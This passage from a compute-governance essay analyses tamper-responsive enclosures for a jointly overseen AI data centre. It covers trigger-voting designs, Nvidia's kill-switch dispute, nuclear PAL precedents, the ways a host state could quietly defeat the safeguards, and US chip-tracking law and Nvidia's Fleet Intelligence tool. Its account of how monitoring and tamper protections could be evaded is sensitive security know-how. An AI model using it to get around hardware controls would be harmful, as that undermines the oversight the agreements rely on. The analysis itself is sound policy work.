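A host may worry about that power too, since its partners could use it as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimum level of service that no vote could revoke, so that the host could always run its accelerators at reduced speed. The level is hard to choose, because setting it too high leaves the partners little control and setting it too low gives the host little protection. The partners also could not fix a security flaw in the minimum version without the host's cooperation. The parties could deliver licence updates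 through a *data diode*, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, to reassure the host that the updates do not carry its data out.

#### Repairs

If nobody could switch off the tamper response, repairs would be extremely expensive. At the failure rate assumed earlier, technicians would open about 420 servers a year. If each opening destroyed the accelerators, the site would lose $134 million worth a year, a third of what it paid for all its accelerators. The partners would need a way to disarm the response, and a holder would try to obtain it.

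A stolen disarming code would do less damage if each code worked only once, on one server, and with three partners' signatures. The server should also erase its keys and clear its memory before it accepts the code. A holder that obtained a code would then get eight working accelerators but no model weights.

#### Three independent triggers

The partners might trust the response more if each of three governments built its own trigger. They would then have to choose between letting any one trigger set off the response and requiring at least two. The table assumes that each trigger misses 1% of intrusions and has a 1% chance of a false alarm per server each year, and that the triggers' errors are independent.

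| | Any one trigger is enough | Two of three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing an intrusion | 1 in a million | 1 in 3,400 |
| Servers lost to false alarms each year | 37 | Fewer than one |
| Chance of missing an intrusion if the host has disabled one trigger | 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| If one government sabotages the site through its trigger | It can destroy every server | It needs a second trigger to fire |

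Requiring two triggers instead of one before the hardware disables itself protects the host better but the partners less. Petrie and Aarne favour sensors that trigger the response independently, but they suggest two-out-of-three voting for rule-checking processors from different manufacturers. They note that using several manufacturers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the chip. The parties could use both rules in the same server, so that any one trigger erases the keys, which the partners can reload, but two are needed to destroy the accelerators.

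### The dispute over kill switches

Governments and companies have already argued about whether AI chips should contain switches that someone else controls. In July 2025 China's cyber regulator called in Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. At the time, US lawmakers were proposing mandatory location checks for exported chips.

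Nvidia denied the claim and also opposed the idea in principle. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 and that gave officials a way to read the messages. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and users trusted it less because officials had access. The statement compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

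Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that the company had recently estimated the revenue lost to halted H20 sales at roughly $8 billion, and that it published the statement in English and Chinese. But the argument about a single point of failure is good, because at the example site a flaw in a remote trigger would let an attacker destroy 10,000 accelerators without entering the building.

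Nvidia's statement is mainly about controls that can disable a chip remotely, without the user's knowledge and consent. The flexHEG response would be public, the host would agree to it in advance, and no outside command could trigger it. But the host could not turn it off, and Nvidia also objects to controls that users cannot turn off. The company accepts features such as remotely wiping a phone because the user controls them.

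A host could also doubt that a trigger described as self-contained really was. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might hide sabotage in the hardware, to be set off by a signal or a timer. It might instead introduce small errors that slowed the host's work without an obvious cause. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Testing alone could not rule out a hidden switch. Testers could send signals for years without setting off a switch that responded only to a particular 128-bit code, so they would have to find the circuit itself.

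Someone who hacked the cooling system could overheat the hall and remotely trigger even a design built in good faith. Designers could reduce this risk by making the hardware erase its keys in response to temperature alone, but destroy the chips only if the casing is also broken.

### What the host knows and its partners do not

Tests would not give all five governments the same beliefs. If the host's engineers took part, they would learn how the enclosures worked and might find a flaw. The host would have a reason to report that the tamper response was excellent and keep the flaw secret for later use. If the partners kept the host out of the tests, it would have little reason to believe the results.

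A partner's intelligence agency might also know how to defeat the enclosure and keep the method secret because it worked on other governments' equipment. Each government would therefore want to attack some samples itself, and none could be sure that the others had reported everything they found.

Petrie and colleagues accept that early systems would not be entirely trustworthy, partly because nobody had monitored the production of the chips. They expect confidence to grow through use, outside attacks and joint reviews of the design. They also argue that an agreement can survive without complete trust if cheating is not attractive enough. In their simple model, an agreement to limit AI development is stable if three things hold:

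- Cheating gives a country at most a 75% chance of winning the race.
- Developing AI without coordination brings at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.
- Winning is no more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power.

If the existing balance is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, cheating at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, almost the same as staying in the agreement. A tamper response that the host believed in would lower its estimate of the chance of gaining a winning position by seizing the site. If it put that chance at 25%, winning would have to be about 4.4 times as good as the existing balance before seizure was worthwhile.

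### Coded locks on nuclear weapons in allied countries

The closest precedent is the *permissive action link* (PAL), a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. In the late 1950s the United States kept nuclear weapons in several NATO countries, some for use by allied aircraft. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 worried that only a few American guards protected the weapons from the host countries' forces. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those for American units.

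A PAL keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The details are secret, but public accounts describe later versions that lock up after a few wrong attempts. Some weapons also have a *command disable* feature, which lets the American guards destroy critical parts without causing a nuclear explosion. Some can reportedly sense tampering and disable themselves. In all these cases the nuclear material remains, so a thief might still be able to extract it and use it in another weapon.

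The hosts could accept the locks fairly easily because the weapons belonged to the United States and stayed in the custody of American troops. The hosts also gained a share in NATO's nuclear defence, probably on the best terms they could get. Some of the resistance came from American officers, who feared that the locks would prevent them from firing the weapons in a war.

The attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 was the kind of crisis the locks are meant for. The authorities arrested the Turkish commander of Incirlik air base, where the United States is widely believed to store nuclear bombs, and cut off the base's outside electricity for about a week. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to take the bombs, so the episode did not test the locks.

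A locked bomb can sit without mains power for a week and lose nothing, whereas a blackout that long could make a data centre's servers erase their keys or destroy their accelerators.

The example site would need more trust than a bomb store in other ways. The host's own staff could run the servers, whereas American troops guard the bombs. Five governments would have to be satisfied that the site's protections worked, while the United States designed the bomb locks and only had to convince itself. A server has to keep readable weights in memory whenever it answers queries, but bombs stay locked almost all the time. Defeating the lock on one bomb gives a thief one bomb, but a holder who defeats one of the 1,250 servers can copy the weights onto any suitable machine.

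Disabling a data centre by mistake could also interrupt the host country's hospitals, companies and government offices that used it, whereas disabling a bomb by mistake would deprive the United States of one weapon. PALs show that allies will accept machines on their territory that only a foreign government can unlock, but those allies' public services did not depend on the machines.

### A host that prepares

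A host that expects to break the agreement one day can weaken the tamper response without touching a sealed server, starting by stockpiling ordinary accelerators. If the response destroyed the site's 10,000 accelerators, a host with no others would lose most of its computing power. If the host had another 10,000 in a warehouse, it could replace them and would need only the weights. Petrie and colleagues expect some actors to stockpile unsealed chips, and they point out that a state with its own chip factories could leave an agreement gradually by making unsealed chips again. They suggest monitoring the factories and registering every powerful AI chip in an international database.

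The host could also recruit the people who repair the servers. Suppose the partners employ 30 technicians, three of whom the host has secretly recruited, and choose a team at random for each of the 420 repairs a year. The table gives the chance that a team made up entirely of recruited technicians opens at least one server within a year.

| Technicians per repair | Chance for one repair | Chance within a year |
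|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 10% |
| 4 | None | None |

Such a team could reseal a server with a disabled sensor and report that the repair went normally. The partners could use larger teams, require at least two nationalities in each, or have someone abroad watch the work on video. Each precaution slows repairs, and a government that controls the visas can decide who comes to do them.

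A gradual takeover might be the hardest to stop. The host could ask for more local technicians, less sensitive alarms after a series of false ones, a store of spare parts on site, and permission to open servers in an emergency when no foreign team was available. Each request might be reasonable, but together they could give the host control of the tamper response. The partners could write limits into the agreement from the start, such as allowing no more than 12 servers, about 1% of the site, to be open or disarmed at once.

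They could also leave early. If the host began replacing foreign staff or blocking visits, three partners could sign a command that erased every server's keys but left the accelerators undamaged. This would be the most defensible use of a remote trigger, because the servers would still be connected and the partners could undo it by reloading the keys. A ten-day false alarm would cost $3 million to $4 million, based on the earlier estimate for idle accelerators. The partners would have to decide while the evidence was still ambiguous, which might be hard if their own companies depended on the site.

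### Law and products in December 2026

Current American policy on exported chips focuses on knowing where they are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips* reports that the bill would have required location checks on export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law, and required exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. The Commerce and Defense departments would also have had to study other security mechanisms and require them later "if appropriate".

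The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it (The Straits Times, *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*). The same article reported the semiconductor industry's objection that mandatory tracking could be costly. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the bill in the final defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

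As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package, though it has passed such a package every year for half a century. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. None of the reports describes a requirement that chips disable themselves. If the final text still includes the study of other mechanisms, that study could lead to American law on tamper response.

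Nvidia's own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses a program that customers install on their servers to send data about the accelerators' condition to a service Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the program's code and says it can read data but not change the machine. Once a day or on request, the service also checks signed measurements from each accelerator to confirm that it is genuine and that its firmware and settings are as expected. This check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

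Nvidia can also estimate which country a chip is in from how long its messages take to reach the company's servers, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 km from the server.

The tool was optional when Nvidia launched it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in November 2026 the company began requiring it from cloud providers in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to some AI cloud providers elsewhere outside the United States, so that they can show American auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang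 faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 accelerators, ten times as many as the example site has.

Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start or how auditors would verify locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it had not disclosed any penalties either. The company also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. Inspectors can be fooled, and Exame reports that American prosecutors have accused smugglers of using replica servers to do so, though no court had ruled on the allegation.

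Fleet Intelligence could help partners notice a host that was stockpiling chips, if the stockpiled chips were connected to it. It would do little against a seizure. A seized data centre has not moved, so if a covert holder left the program running, the location check would give the same result as before. If the holder read the weights without changing the firmware or settings, the integrity check would probably pass too. A holder acting openly could disconnect the software. Nvidia could see that the accelerators had stopped reporting but could not stop them, because the software cannot disable a chip (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*).

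No company is publicly known to sell an AI accelerator with tamper response, although some key-storage devices have it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working flexHEG system would cost $10 million to $100 million, and that it could be deployed in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. Their plan uses tamper-evident enclosures and would leave any promising design for a tamper-responsive enclosure to a separate project. They think governments with classified knowledge of hardware security might be better placed to judge whether such a design could work. The other parties would then have to accept that judgement without seeing the classified evidence behind it.
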